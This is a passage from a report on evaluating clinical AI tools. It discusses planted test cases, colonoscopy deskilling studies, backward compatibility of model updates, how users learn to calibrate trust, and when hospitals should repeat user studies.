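Evaluators can plant cases with wrong advice to study how users respond without waiting for the AI to err. If 50 nurses each see two planted cases, evaluators get 100 responses to wrong advice, as many as they would get by auditing 2,000 real recommendations if the AI's error rate were 5%. Evaluators also know the right answers to planted cases in advance.

For years, airport security has used software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' real bags. The screener then learns that the threat was a test. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails for a similar purpose, and Evans and colleagues ran a medical version by hiding test mammograms in normal screening work. These tests check whether people find a target, whereas a test of deference would also attach wrong advice to the fictitious case.

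The method suits work done from records or images, such as reading scans or monitoring intensive-care patients remotely. Its ethical limits go beyond the rule against planting advice about real patients. Staff should know that tests occur, though not when, and should learn the answer as soon as they respond. The software must also withdraw the fictitious case before anybody else acts on it, so that doctors are not called away from real patients.

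Even a well-run test takes attention from real patients, so I would suspend tests when the ward is short of staff. The tests would then not cover the shifts when nurses are most likely to accept a wrong score, so I would study those shifts by audit.

Planted cases may also keep people alert. That's a benefit if the hospital continues to plant them, but the results are then weak evidence about hospitals that don't.

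### Whether people lose skill

Unaided skill helps users work when the system is down and catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose that, in 100 cases where the score is wrong, nurses would be right alone in 80, but switch to the wrong answer in 35% of those 80 after seeing the score. These 28 harmful switches, added to the 20 cases they would get wrong alone, make 48 errors. If their skill declines and they would be right alone in only 70 cases, the same switching rate produces an average of 54.5 errors but only 24.5 harmful switches. An evaluator who compares assisted work only with current unaided work would conclude that the score had become less harmful. The hospital therefore needs a record of unaided performance from before launch.

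The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish centres that introduced ENDO-AID, another polyp-marking program, in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from about the three months before the introduction with those from AI-off days in the three months after it. The comparison excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

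Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the introduction of AI and 22.4% of the 648 after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89).

But other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Busier endoscopists may have searched less thoroughly, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers couldn't adjust fully for differences between the patients, because the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. They also had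 no data on how long endoscopists spent searching.

The examinations done with AI point towards one of these explanations. In the second period, endoscopists using ENDO-AID found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the unaided rate before the software arrived. Randomised trials of such software show an average gain of about 8 percentage points. If unaided skill had fallen by 6 points and the software had added 8, the aided rate should have been around 30%. Either the software helped much less than usual, or something else lowered detection both with and without AI.

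The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. We calculate that the five women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. Rates also fell most at centres where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

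Whatever the cause, the results raise a problem for trials that alternate between AI-on and AI-off days. The software looks beneficial when 25.3% is compared with 22.4%, but harmful when it is compared with the earlier 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that control groups in some published trials may have been weakened in the same way.

### Replies and later studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, argue against treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. They distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist who spends less effort scanning for polyps might spend more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI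 is missing or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling practice with the AI switched off.

That advice seems sound even if the Polish result turns out to be a false alarm, but the idea that endoscopists redirected their attention usefully is also untested. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

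In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested for a lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with GI Genius, then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

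| Polyp of at least 5 mm found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall of about 5 points, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The experienced endoscopists also gained nothing from the software while they had it, and people who don't rely on a tool have little to lose when it is removed. The inexperienced endoscopists had an average of 17 months to improve between the first and last phases, and any improvement could hide a loss.

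Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, if people search less carefully during the months when they use AI and recover after it has gone. A Japanese study gives some reason to doubt this. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from a centre that installed detection software in half of its rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without it did not decline, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved. As in Poland, aided and unaided work went on side by side. However, this was one centre, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study team included developers of the software. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, which can't be right, since all 19 were experienced.)

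A loss of skill is plausible but unproven, and the evidence comes from one visual task. None of these studies shows what happens to doctors who get diagnoses from a language model every day.

A better test would be to schedule AI-off days at some centres and, over the same months, follow similar centres that never had AI. The veterans' network had 97 such centres but no planned AI-off days. It has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities, which will make that comparison much harder.

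A hospital can monitor its staff only as a group, because each person does too few examinations. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% with 80% power takes about 810 unaided examinations in each period, and the Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each in three months. For the ward's nurses, practising on past or simulated patients with the score hidden would be safer than withholding the score while they treat real patients.

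### When a better version causes new errors

Users learn where a system is reliable, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions about them.

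Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a game where online workers checked 150 objects for defects with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept the AI's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the computer work out the answer, for no gain. The AI always failed on objects with certain visible features, such as blue squares, so workers could learn when to reject its advice. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%.

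Workers did better when the new version failed only on some of the objects the old version had got wrong, such as *small* blue squares. When it failed on objects the old version had got right, they did worse than workers whose AI had not been updated, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

Developers can check for this before release with a compatibility score:

*compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right*

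Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee high compatibility. In six comparisons on real datasets, Bansal and colleagues retrained a model on 5,000 examples instead of 200, a more drastic change than product updates usually involve. The new model was always better overall, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

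An update with high compatibility can still introduce errors that nurses may miss. Suppose the ward's old score was right on 900 of 1,000 patients, the new one is right on 930, and both are right on 870. Compatibility is 870 out of 900, or about 97%. But 30 of the new score's 70 errors concern patients whom the old one got right, and nurses may have learned not to check the score for patients like these. The hospital should review the 30 errors individually to see how dangerous they are.

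An update to a language model can change the wording and length of its explanations as well as its answers, so wrong advice may become more persuasive even if it becomes rarer. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may change it without the hospital doing anything. The purchase contract should therefore require notice of updates and time to run the old and new versions on the same cases.

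### Whether people can learn to adjust

People can learn to correct for a misleading AI under good conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then a simulated AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the stated confidence could help them judge. The AI was right half the time, and each participant did 50 trials with one of four versions of it.

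| AI's stated confidence | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Well centred | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants who used the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Those whose AI showed reversed confidence learned much less well. In that group, 44% stayed at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

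Li and Steyvers fitted a simple model of how people translate the AI's confidence into a belief that it is right:

*log-odds of belief = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of stated confidence*

After each trial, the model adjusts both baseline trust and sensitivity according to how wrong the belief was. With reversed confidence, successful learners ended with a sensitivity of about −2.2, so they had learned to distrust high confidence. The others ended near zero, meaning they had come to ignore the confidence figure, which is safer than believing it but leaves its information unused.

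If this carries over to real systems, users should cope better with an update that makes an AI generally overconfident than with one that makes it unreliable where it used to be dependable. But the participants didn't have to unlearn habits from an earlier version, and they had ideal feedback, seeing about 25 wrong answers in about nine minutes. A nurse using a score that is wrong in 5% of cases would need about 500 recommendations to see 25 errors, and she might never find out which recommendations were wrong. Hospitals can't assume that staff will adjust by themselves, but a short practice session on cases that the new version gets wrong could speed up the learning.

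### When to repeat the user study

Running the old and new versions on the same stored cases is cheap, and a hospital should do it for every update. It should run a new study with users if:

- the new version makes dangerous errors on cases that the old version got right
- the presentation changes, for example through an added explanation or a different alarm threshold, even if the model is the same
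- a new group of users or patients is involved, or users have much less time per case than in the original study
- the AI's error rate on current patients rises above the rate that the safety claim assumed
- an audit or planted cases suggest that users exceed the limit on harmful switches
- unaided performance falls below its level at launch by more than an agreed margin

A fix that only makes the software load faster probably doesn't need one, unless slow loading had been giving nurses time to form their own view.

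The new study can be much smaller than the original trial. After an update, evaluators can concentrate on cases where the two versions differ, mixed with enough ordinary cases to keep nurses from becoming suspicious. To detect a rise in the harmful-switch rate from 40% to 60%, they need about 95 chances for a harmful switch with each version. Two groups of 24 nurses could supply these if each nurse had four, but evaluators should recruit somewhat more because answers from the same nurse tend to be similar. The hospital should keep using the old version until the results are in, if the vendor allows it.
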